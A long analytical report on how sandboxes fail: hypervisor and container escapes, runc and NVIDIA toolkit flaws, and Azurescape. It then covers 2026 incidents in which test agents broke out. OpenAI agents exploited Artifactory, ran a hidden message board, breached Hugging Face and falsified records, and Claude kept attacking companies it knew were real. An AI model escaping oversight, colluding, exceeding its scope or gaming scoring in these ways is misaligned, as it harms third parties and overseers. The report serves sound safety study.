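### Smaller hypervisors and verified kernels

Critics argue that hypervisors are too complex to trust. According to Zhu and colleagues, a typical one has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and Insinuator concluded that "complexity kills security". The usual reply is that an operator does not have to use all that code.

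An operator can start by removing devices. The model in the Trail of Bits test found a flaw in QEMU's display code but could not use it, because the engineer had started the virtual machine without a display. Nobody knew about the flaw at the time, so no patch could have helped. An agent that works through a command line doesn't need a graphics card, a sound card or a floppy drive, and removing them leaves an attacker fewer programs to send malformed data to.

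Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor take this further by including only a few devices. Their developers also wrote them in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Wilhelm thought this would rule out the large majority of the bugs researchers had found in older programs such as QEMU. Firecracker also limits itself to 55 types of request to the host's kernel, so an attacker who took it over would have fewer ways to attack the host.

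This approach has had some success. When Trail of Bits ran the same model against Firecracker, the model crashed the machine through flaws in the Linux kernel but did not escape. Vercel calls small virtual machines of this kind the standard way to run agents' code, and OpenAI has also moved toward using them.

A small hypervisor removes much of the code that an attacker could use, but the host's kernel, one of the largest programs on the machine, remains. In the PwnEscape case, Vercel's sandboxes used Firecracker, and pwn.ai found no misconfiguration in them. The flaw was in the host kernel's network code, which processes a guest's traffic however small the hypervisor is. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that researchers have turned the flaw into a full breakout.

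Formal verification aims to prove the remaining code correct. The best-known example is seL4, a very small kernel that can also serve as a hypervisor. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C code meet the kernel's specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, that code contains no implementation bugs. Later proofs showed that the kernel can keep programs from reading or changing each other's data. Device emulators and drivers run above seL4 as ordinary programs, so an attacker who took one over would have only the access the kernel had granted it.

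The proofs assume that the processor works as documented, and they do not cover timing leaks such as those Spectre exploits. They apply only to certain processors and configurations. The original proof also assumed that the start-up code and some low-level code were correct. Hardware that can write directly to memory needs separate controls. Programs that run above the kernel, including the emulated devices that caused so many of the QEMU escapes, usually have no proof. A flaw in one of them could still expose everything that program is allowed to reach.

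Even a complete proof would address only one of the four classes of fault. It can rule out bugs in the code it covers, but it cannot show that the specification forbids everything the operator would want to forbid, or that the system is configured correctly and stays that way. A host with a fully verified kernel would still forward an agent's traffic to any address its operator had left open.

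## Container escapes and misconfigured containers

A container shares its host's kernel, so a single kernel bug can allow an escape. Containers are also set up by helper programs that run with full privileges on the host, and an administrator can relax almost any of a container's restrictions by changing a setting.

### What a container restricts

Container software usually applies two more restrictions besides namespaces, control groups and capabilities. A filter blocks some system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start a process or use the network. Access control systems such as AppArmor and SELinux can also deny a process access to files that ordinary file permissions would allow.

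Linux presents many kernel settings as files in a special directory, and a few of these settings apply to the whole machine rather than to a single container. A process that could change them might crash the host or take it over, so the container software hides them or makes them read-only. A user namespace adds a second layer of protection by making the container's administrator account an ordinary account outside the container. The kernel then blocks such changes even if those protections fail.

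The kernel enforces all these restrictions. Filtering system calls puts some kernel code out of reach, but programs still need to open files, use memory and exchange data with each other, so any container can reach the kernel code that handles those operations.

A flaw made public in 2026 was in the part of the Linux kernel that lets programs on one computer communicate. Whittaker (2026), in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*, reports that an unprivileged process in a standard container could use it to gain root, the account with full control, on the host. Because of an implementation bug, the kernel kept using memory it had already released. Linux developers fixed the bug on 6 August. The security firm DepthFirst published a working attack on 22 September, and a day later Ubuntu still listed its two latest long-term releases as vulnerable.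 The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) also described the newer release as unpatched.

For almost seven weeks, then, an operator could install every Ubuntu update and still run containers with a known vulnerability. Whittaker found no confirmed attacks. In June 2026, however, the US agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting an older Linux kernel flaw, published in 2022, according to the Taiwanese technology site iThome, which classifies the flaw as a container escape. The attackers may not have been escaping containers, because the flaw also gives an ordinary user more privileges on a machine that runs no containers.

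### A design flaw or the wrong tool

Containers share a kernel by design. Because they need no virtual hardware, they lose little or no performance and let an operator fit more programs onto each machine, as Gkortzis and colleagues explained in 2016. On this view, containers are a good way to package and run software the operator already trusts, but the wrong tool for holding hostile code. The developers of LXC, one of the older container systems, take this position in their security policy. They regard any container without a user namespace as fundamentally insecure, so they do not count an escape from one as a security issue. The cloud security company Wiz similarly advises against relying on containers alone for isolation.

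The opposing view is that makers and cloud companies offer containers as a barrier and should take responsibility when it fails. The maintainers of runc, the program that starts most containers, rate escapes as high-severity vulnerabilities and work hard to fix them, which would make little sense if users weren't meant to rely on the boundary. Microsoft advertised its container service as a way to run applications "without managing virtual machines". *Finding Azurescape*, by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls a container's ability to read the host's copy of the program that started it a "rarely discussed design flaw" in Linux containers.

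Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify whose design we are judging. A container that shares its host's kernel is working as designed. But an operator's plan to hold hostile code with only a container has a design flaw, because the next kernel bug will defeat it even if the operator makes no mistakes. The trait Unit 42 identified is a flaw in the container software itself, since no contained program needs that access.

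Early vulnerability counts made containers look safer than this. Gkortzis and colleagues found only 34 published flaws in five container products up to July 2016, compared with 540 in eight hypervisors. Twelve of the 34 concerned permissions and access control. The team attributed the low total to the products being new, since Docker, the best-known tool for building and running containers, had appeared only in 2013. They also searched by product and technology name, so the count probably left out most bugs in the shared kernel.

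### Repeated flaws in runc

Docker and Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, both use runc to create and start containers, according to SecurityWeek. Setting up a container safely is difficult because runc has the host's full privileges while it works with files from the container's image, which an attacker may have written.

In 2019 researchers disclosed a flaw that let a malicious container overwrite the host's copy of runc and take over the host. The flaw had been in runc since at least October 2016, more than two years earlier. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a 2024 flaw called Leaky Vessels, in which an open reference to a host directory leaked into the container. A specially made container could use that reference to reach the host's files. Rashidi includes the case in a survey of agent security because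 many agent sandboxes use the same software and inherit its weaknesses.

runc's maintainers disclosed three more escapes in November 2025. Sarai (2025) explains in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that all three bypassed runc's limits on writing to the kernel's special files. Two affected every known version of runc. In each case, runc did not confirm that a file was what it appeared to be, so an attacker could substitute something else. The maintainers told vendors on 16 October, which gave them 20 days to prepare before the public disclosure on 5 November.

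One of the three was a more sophisticated version of a flaw from 2019. The maintainers' first repair had been fairly limited, and they knew that a variant was possible and had discussed it at conferences as future work. They were preparing a more thorough fix when other researchers reported the problem. No patch was available before November 2025, so an operator whose host was compromised by this attack before then would have been the victim of a bug. But the weakness lasted about six years partly because the first fix blocked one version of the attack and left the underlying problem in place.

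Sarai calls all three mistakes "very easy-to-make" and reports that youki and crun, two other programs that do the same job, had similar flaws. LXC appeared to have some too. The shared cause is that a program with full privileges handles files that the other side controls. This explains why separate teams keep making the same mistake better than carelessness does, and more such bugs are likely as long as the arrangement lasts.

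Enabling user namespaces would have blocked the first two attacks, and running runc itself without root privileges would have blocked most of the third. AppArmor and SELinux could not stop the full version of the third attack, because runc needs permission to write to the files involved.

Repairing runc quickly also caused new problems. The release contained more than 20 patches and substantially changed the program. Before publication, some vendors found that containers occasionally failed to start on busy machines, with a worst-case failure rate of around 3% in Sarai's own stress test. Ubuntu fixed the flaws on 4 November (*USN-7851-1*, 2025), but the new version broke other things, which Ubuntu corrected on 24 November (*USN-7851-2*, 2025). Updates like this one may be why some administrators wait a few weeks before patching.

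The effect of a runc flaw also depends on the software around it. In June 2026, Sarai announced a low-severity flaw that let a malicious image make limited changes to the host's files (*CVE-2026-41579*, 2026). Docker users were safe because Docker places a read-only layer over the part of the image an attacker would have to alter. Some other tools built on runc have no such layer and remained exposed, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-41579*.

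Most of these attacks require control over how a container starts, usually through its image. An agent that only runs commands in a container someone else started lacks that control, so a kernel bug is the more direct threat. A coding agent allowed to build and start its own containers has much more of that control. Sarai points out that ordinary Docker build files are enough to exploit the 2025 flaws.

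### NVIDIA's toolkit and the fix that came back

Many AI programs need a graphics processor (GPU), which a normal container cannot use. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes the host's GPU and its driver files available inside the container. To do this, it runs with the host's privileges while the container is starting, when some of the container's restrictions are not yet in force.

Wiz came across the toolkit while studying companies that run AI models for customers. These companies often put several customers' containers on the same machine, and Wiz wanted to know whether a shared GPU could leak one customer's data to another. The researchers set that question aside when they saw how much the toolkit itself exposed. On 1 September 2024 they reported a flaw that let a malicious image access all the host's files and then take control of the host. The toolkit checked a file's location but used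 that location later, after the container could have changed it. KVM and VMware have had the same kind of bug. NVIDIA released a patch 25 days after the report. Wiz estimated that over 35% of cloud environments were affected.

The patch was incomplete. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that the company's researchers found the remaining gap while reviewing the patch in October. Wiz credits NVIDIA's own security team with finding it, and both may have found it. NVIDIA's record of the second flaw, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359*, dates from February 2025, so a full repair took about five months rather than 25 days. Until then, operators who had installed the first patch had good reason to think they were safe. Wiz withheld the technical details until the second fix was ready.

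The flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, and at some it could have exposed a whole cluster of machines that different customers shared. It also affected gVisor, the substitute kernel that some operators add for stronger isolation, because the toolkit worked from the host and could still place the host's files inside the sandbox. Wiz found that the last step, taking over the host, might need changes to work under gVisor. Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) still recommended gVisor alongside virtual machines in a talk later that year, *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*. That advice is reasonable for kernel bugs, but it gives less protection against flaws in a privileged helper on the host.

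NVIDIA's second fix disabled the feature that had caused the problem. The toolkit had been taking compatibility libraries, which help newer AI software run with an older driver, from the container's image. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 1.17.4 stopped doing this by default. The next version, 1.17.5, restored the compatibility support through a new "hook", a small program that runs on the host while the container starts.

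That hook led to another escape. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the hook ran with the host's privileges but accepted settings from the container's image, including one that could make it run an attacker's code. Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days later. An advisory from the contest's organiser, the Zero Day Initiative (2025), dates the report to NVIDIA to 5 June, which would make the gap 40 days. Older versions of the toolkit had the same weakness in only one mode, so the restored feature exposed many more users.

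This fault was in NVIDIA's product, so even operators who followed the instructions had it. Wiz calls it a "subtle misconfiguration", but under the sorting test it is a built-in fault. The general standard for containers lets hooks of this type inherit an image's settings unless somebody prevents it. NVIDIA's programmers' failure to do so was a bug, though a standard with the opposite default would have prevented it.

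### Settings that leave a container open

An attacker needs none of these bugs if the operator has already removed the restrictions, for example by exposing the interface that controls the containers. Docker's security team, quoted by Trend Micro, treats Docker's programming interface as privileged because anyone who can use it has, in effect, root on the host. If the interface accepts commands from the internet without a password, anyone who finds it can take over the host. Some operators also make the interface available inside a container so that a program there can start other containers. That program can then control the host too, no matter how tightly the operator has restricted its own container.

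Another setting, privileged mode, gives a container nearly all the administrator's powers and access to the host's devices. People use it for programs that manage hardware or run containers of their own. When Wiz's researchers obtained a privileged container in their test, they could change any file on the host, watch its network traffic and inspect its running programs.

A third risk comes from sharing the host's files. Sharing one project folder is normal and fairly safe, but sharing a system directory may give the container the host's passwords, its devices or the interface that controls Docker. Sarai describes a developer tool at SUSE, a Linux company, that shared the host's entire directory of devices with its container. This had apparently worked until the November 2025 patches caused permission errors. Sarai considered the setting neither safe nor advisable, and newer versions of the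 tool had already dropped it. Nobody would have noticed the old setting from the tool's behavior, because a container with too much access still works normally.

An agent that uses any of these settings has no barrier to defeat, so patching the kernel or runc would not stop it. The class of fault depends on how the setting came about. A privileged container that broke the operator's rules from the start is a misconfiguration, while one that somebody made privileged temporarily for debugging and never changed back is operational drift.

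It is hard to say how common such settings are, because an internet scan can find control interfaces that respond to anyone, but not privileged containers or shared folders, which only the operator can count. Research on agents' permissions gives a rough idea of how people configure similar controls. Rashidi summarises ShellSieve, a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands published on GitHub. An AI model proposed ways around the lists, and the researchers tested them in a sandbox. Depending on the type of workaround, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. Published lists may be worse than the ones companies use internally, and a list of forbidden commands is a weaker control than a container. But the result suggests that many people who write restrictions for agents never test whether they work.

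### Azurescape

Azure Container Instances, which opened in July 2017, runs customers' containers on Microsoft's computers. Almost anyone can become a customer, so Microsoft had to plan for hostile containers. It gave each customer a separate virtual machine inside a shared Kubernetes cluster. Customers did not have to manage these virtual machines, but they relied on them for isolation from other customers.

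In 2021 Unit 42 built a container that could identify the software running it. The service was using a version of runc released on 1 October 2016, which had at least two published escape flaws. One was the 2019 flaw, for which the team had written a demonstration at the time. They revised it, ran it on the service and gained root on the underlying machine.

This did not yet put anyone else's data at risk. Microsoft had set aside the virtual machine for the team's own account, and a firewall blocked the team's attempts to reach neighbouring machines. Microsoft had designed the system knowing that containers might fail, and at this stage the design worked.

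The cluster's Kubernetes software was also old, from between November 2017 and October 2018. The team tried to exploit a published flaw from 2018 that should have let them reach other machines, but the attempt failed because Microsoft had moved the vulnerable function into a separate component, called the bridge, and fixed it there. Judging whether a system is vulnerable by its version number alone can therefore mislead.

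While working out why the attack had failed, Unit 42's researchers noticed that the bridge sent an access token to the customer's machine with its requests. The token was unnecessary, since the receiving software accepted requests without one, and the researchers suspected it was left over from an earlier implementation. Anyone with the token could run commands in any container in the cluster, including the one that controlled the cluster. A hostile customer could therefore have read other customers' secrets and run programs in their containers. The cluster the researchers examined held around 100 customers' workloads.

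Microsoft stopped the bridge from sending the token. Unit 42 then found another way to get the same result, because the bridge accepted an address from the customer's machine without checking that it was valid. Microsoft fixed that too. Unit 42 knew of no real attacks. Microsoft told affected customers to revoke privileged credentials that they had placed on the service before 31 August 2021, according to The Hacker News (2021).

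| Fault | Class |
|---|---|
| runc missing a patch for a flaw published in 2019 | Operational drift |
| Unnecessary token sent to customers' machines | Design flaw, or drift if it was a leftover |
| Token valid for commands anywhere in the cluster | Design flaw |
| Address accepted without a check | Implementation bug |

The flaw in the old version of runc was originally the vendor's bug, but leaving it in place was Microsoft's failure, since it became public after the service had opened and Microsoft had years to install the fix. Unit 42 concluded that cloud platforms will inevitably contain zero-days. That is probably true, but this attack started with a flaw that had been public for about two years and for which the researchers already had working code.

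The first repairs also left part of the problem in place. *Azure Container Instances Escape (EN)* (GRoomPang, 2022) describes how another team examined the service in November 2021, two months after the disclosure. Most containers now ran a newer version of runc, which had its own published flaw, but some configurations still used the version Unit 42 had found. This team also escaped to the underlying machine. They could list other customers' workloads but not get into them, because each customer still had a separate virtual machine. They reported the problem on 9 December, and Microsoft patched it on 18 January 2022.

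Rasmussen's account of layered defences may explain why the old runc survived so long. The virtual machines kept customers apart even when a container failed, so the outdated container layer caused no visible harm and updating it would have seemed less urgent. But the token was safe only if hostile customers could not reach the machine that received it, and the container layer had to keep them out. Whoever decided to send the token may not have known that this layer was years out of date.

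### Convenience and defaults

People usually notice a container's restrictions when something fails. An administrator who sees a permission error gives the container more access, and the error disappears. Removing that access later brings no visible benefit and might break something, so it tends to stay. Agents increase the pressure to widen access because they attempt so many different actions. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and approving its actions constantly. Somebody who wants to leave an agent working overnight will choose unrestricted access, because constant approval requires them to be there.

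Defaults matter because they apply even to people who never make a choice. Installing NVIDIA's toolkit makes it the standard way for Docker to start containers, and many AI platforms come with it already installed, so some operators may not have known they were using the vulnerable code. Up to version 1.17.3, the second flaw was exploitable with default settings. In 1.17.4, it was exploitable only if somebody had deliberately switched the old feature back on, so operators who left the setting alone were protected from it.

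NVIDIA had already tightened another default in version 1.17.3 of the toolkit, which no longer accepted a path inside the container for one of its helper programs unless the operator explicitly allowed it. A good default can protect users from a flaw before anyone reports it, as Docker's read-only layer did with the 2026 runc flaw.

But makers are under the same pressure as administrators. NVIDIA restored its compatibility feature one version after switching it off, presumably because customers needed it, and the replacement allowed a new escape. A safer default also helps only the operators who install it. A repaired runc was available from 2019, but Microsoft was still starting some customers' containers with the 2016 version in January 2022.

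## AI agents that left their test environments, 2024 to 2026

In the break-outs described so far, people looked for a way out, sometimes with an AI model's help. By 2026, AI agents were reaching other organisations' systems during tests, usually without anyone asking them to leave the test environment. Most of these tests measured hacking ability. Developers run them before releasing a model, usually with the safeguards that stop customers from using it for cyberattacks switched off, to see what it can do without them. The agent typically has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag, so the environment has to contain an agent that has been told to attack computers.

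### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had put Claude Mythos Preview in a restricted environment and told it to try to escape. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model succeeded, using an exploit that Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) called "moderately sophisticated". It then messaged the researcher overseeing the test and published details of what it had done. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the researcher had asked for the escape and the message, but the model went further and built a route to the wider internet.

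Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly and offered it only to approved partners working on defensive security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026). Like the later Trail of Bits experiment, the case is good evidence of ability but weaker evidence of what a model would do unprompted. The description "moderately sophisticated" is also too vague to show whether the underlying fault was a bug or a misconfiguration.

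### A package service that became the way out

OpenAI ran its test agents in containers without direct access to the internet. To let them install software, the company gave them access to its own installation of JFrog's Artifactory, which fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. Some workloads could also read web pages through a second, centrally controlled service, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Because Artifactory could reach the internet, the isolation depended on it passing on nothing except packages.

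Agents began misusing the service in the spring, while OpenAI was still training them. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to get internet access through Artifactory. On May 12 another agent, which was missing a file, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. Agents could use it without hacking because OpenAI's design gave many of them the same Artifactory credential.

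On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.

A month later the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. On June 26 they combined the shared credential with a previously unknown flaw in an old part of Artifactory and became its administrators. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

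The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy traffic knocked Artifactory offline late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage found that someone had administrator-level control of the service. They took it down, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI blocked the flaw the agents had used. It reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although the responders on June 27 had seen it. Similarly, one group at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had received a warning that never reached the people who needed it.

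Agents got around the repairs within a day of the restart. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. On July 9, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of them when it tried to reach the internet directly from there, but that agent then got out through Artifactory, which was a permitted service.

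The agents suspected that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had material about their test. On July 10 an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Between July 11 and 13, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their code on 41 of its production servers. They gained full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They also took over an application that another customer of the cloud company Modal had left accessible without a password, and used it as a base.

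Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face incident only because they were also attacking OpenAI. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after that alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store and used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to escape from a container to its host machine. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. OpenAI announced this on July 21, eight weeks after agents had first used Artifactory to reach the internet.

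### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's invitation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, out of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

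About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, but without some of its usual safeguards. The research model was partly trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI reviewed that training and found cases where agents were rewarded for solving tasks by probing the surrounding infrastructure. This behaviour became more common as training went on.

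Many of the tasks gave an agent little reason to stay within the rules. OpenAI used 898 ExploitGym tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

The two reports differ on why hundreds of agents attacked another company. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't rely on this method because they expected the scoring program to read their records and reject a flag obtained that way, and they attacked the company partly to learn how to get around that check.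 OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

### How the faults at OpenAI combined

The flaws in Artifactory were zero-day bugs, so neither the June takeover nor the July route out shows a failure to install updates. OpenAI blocked one flaw on July 5 and 6, but agents were using another by July 8, so fixing the known bug did little to restore the isolation.

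The shared credential was a design flaw, and so was letting agents that were supposed to work separately share one installation of Artifactory. METR understood that Artifactory was not explicitly designed to hide one user's activity from another. After OpenAI removed the shared credential, agents could still leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages. The message board was therefore an open path between sandboxes. Reaching the internet was an escape because agents had to defeat Artifactory's restrictions to do it.

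The missed warnings are a case of operational drift. OpenAI had judged the environment safe because it assumed that agents could not reach the internet or each other. Staff had evidence against this assumption in late May and again on June 27, but the tests continued. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. This defence is partly convincing for June 27, since hacking tests normally produce network scanning, and Vaughan found that frequent warnings at NASA had come to look normal. The defence is weaker for July 7. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a service at the edge of their sandbox, and it restarted the tests two days after finding out.

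The Linux kernel flaw was public and recent when agents used it on July 19, so it counts as a bug or as drift depending on whether OpenAI had already had a fair chance to patch it. It played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

None of these faults alone could have caused the whole incident. A zero-day gave agents a way out, the message board spread each discovery to hundreds of other agents, impossible tasks gave them a reason to keep looking, and the decisions to continue gave them time. Better monitoring could have shortened that time even if the bugs had remained. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

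### Tests that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The runs involved test environments from Irregular, a security company whose environments OpenAI and Meta have also used. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

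Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. Irregular had invented a target company for the exercise, but the company's name matched a real company's web domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

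In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One was a scanner that a security company uses to check new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

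The earliest of these runs dated from April, but nobody noticed them until July. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic started looking on July 23 and by the next day had found evidence of all three incidents in its own records.

While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. This raised the total from six runs to seven. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as severe.

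For Anthropic, the internet connection was a misconfiguration, because its plan called for a sealed environment. It is less clear whether Irregular enabled the connection by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. If Irregular enabled the connection on purpose for this exercise, its environment worked as built and the mistake was in the agreement between the two companies. Testing the connection before the first run would have exposed the problem either way.

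The test also had design flaws. Anthropic did not tell Claude in the prompt which systems to leave alone. Irregular had checked the invented company's name but missed the little-known real domain. If somebody had registered the domain after that check, the clash would have come from drift rather than a design flaw. Irregular now recognises that such names need checking again before each run.

Irregular says that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", which does not fit well with Anthropic's statement that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The name clash explains the attacks by Opus 4.7 but is unrelated to the malicious package on PyPI. Irregular may be using "issue" to mean only the first of Anthropic's incidents, which its account focuses on, but then its summary leaves out the rest.

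Irregular also argues that the incident is weak evidence about any particular model, because the real company was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. Weak security explains why the attacks succeeded, but not why a model kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Irregular argues more convincingly that such incidents are hard to detect. Nearly everything in the logs of a hacking test looks suspicious, and these incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps.

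Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Irregular says that several of its customers were involved and that their later disclosures all refer to the issue Anthropic announced on July 30. Counting each company's announcement as a separate containment failure would therefore overstate the number of faults, but not the number of attacks.

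### Internet access that AISI granted on purpose

AISI deliberately let its agents reach the internet so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a skilled human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

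Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions outside the test, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are far higher than those in Anthropic's review, but the two sets of tests are hard to compare. AISI's agents had an open internet connection, and nobody had told them they didn't. Some runs also built on earlier ones, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, the code-sharing site, that later agents found and used.

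In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

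The activity lasted from July 25 to July 28. On the morning of the last day, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. This was much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic, although the alert came from general security monitoring, not from monitoring built for the test.

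The main fault was operational drift. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already had a remedy in the fine-grained network controls it used in all its other evaluations.

In some runs, errors in the prompt made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond the intended scope. As at OpenAI, this may have pushed agents toward breaking the rules. AISI notes that this cannot be the full explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. The prompt also did not prohibit using the internet to target people, which was a design flaw. AISI had thought such instructions might be unnecessary for models that had already received safety training.

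### Disputes over what went wrong

AISI says its case was not an escape, which is correct under the definitions used here. The agents left through a connection AISI had provided, and none tried to break out of the virtual machines. Anthropic likewise said Claude had used "an open path", whereas the OpenAI models had exploited an unknown flaw. The OpenAI case involved both kinds of route. The kind of route an agent used does not indicate how severe the incident was.

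On July 30, Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. It said that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because it had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access, and that its most recent model had stopped once it realised the systems were real.

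Anthropic changed its position a month later. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, named two alignment problems as well as the operational failure. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

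The later assessment had better evidence because researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI incident, after editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The reruns also made the July account less encouraging. The research model that had stopped by itself kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

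AISI was less certain about its own case. In August, it could not yet tell when its agents had understood that their actions were real, or to what extent they had believed they were in a fictional test.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The open connection explains how Claude could reach its victims, while the model's conduct explains why it attacked them. The four classes of fault cover only how Claude could reach them, because they describe barriers and the people who run them. A sandbox can have the same misconfiguration for months without consequences if the agents inside never use it, and this one affected only a tiny share of runs.

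### How much outsiders have been able to check

Most of what is known about OpenAI's missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation focused on July 7 to 13. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of the safeguards or the company's response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Its investigation therefore provides independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but does not corroborate OpenAI's account of the June 27 alert and the July 7 restart.

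METR also worked under practical limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and could not rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them. Agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, although every example METR found was a small and obvious test.

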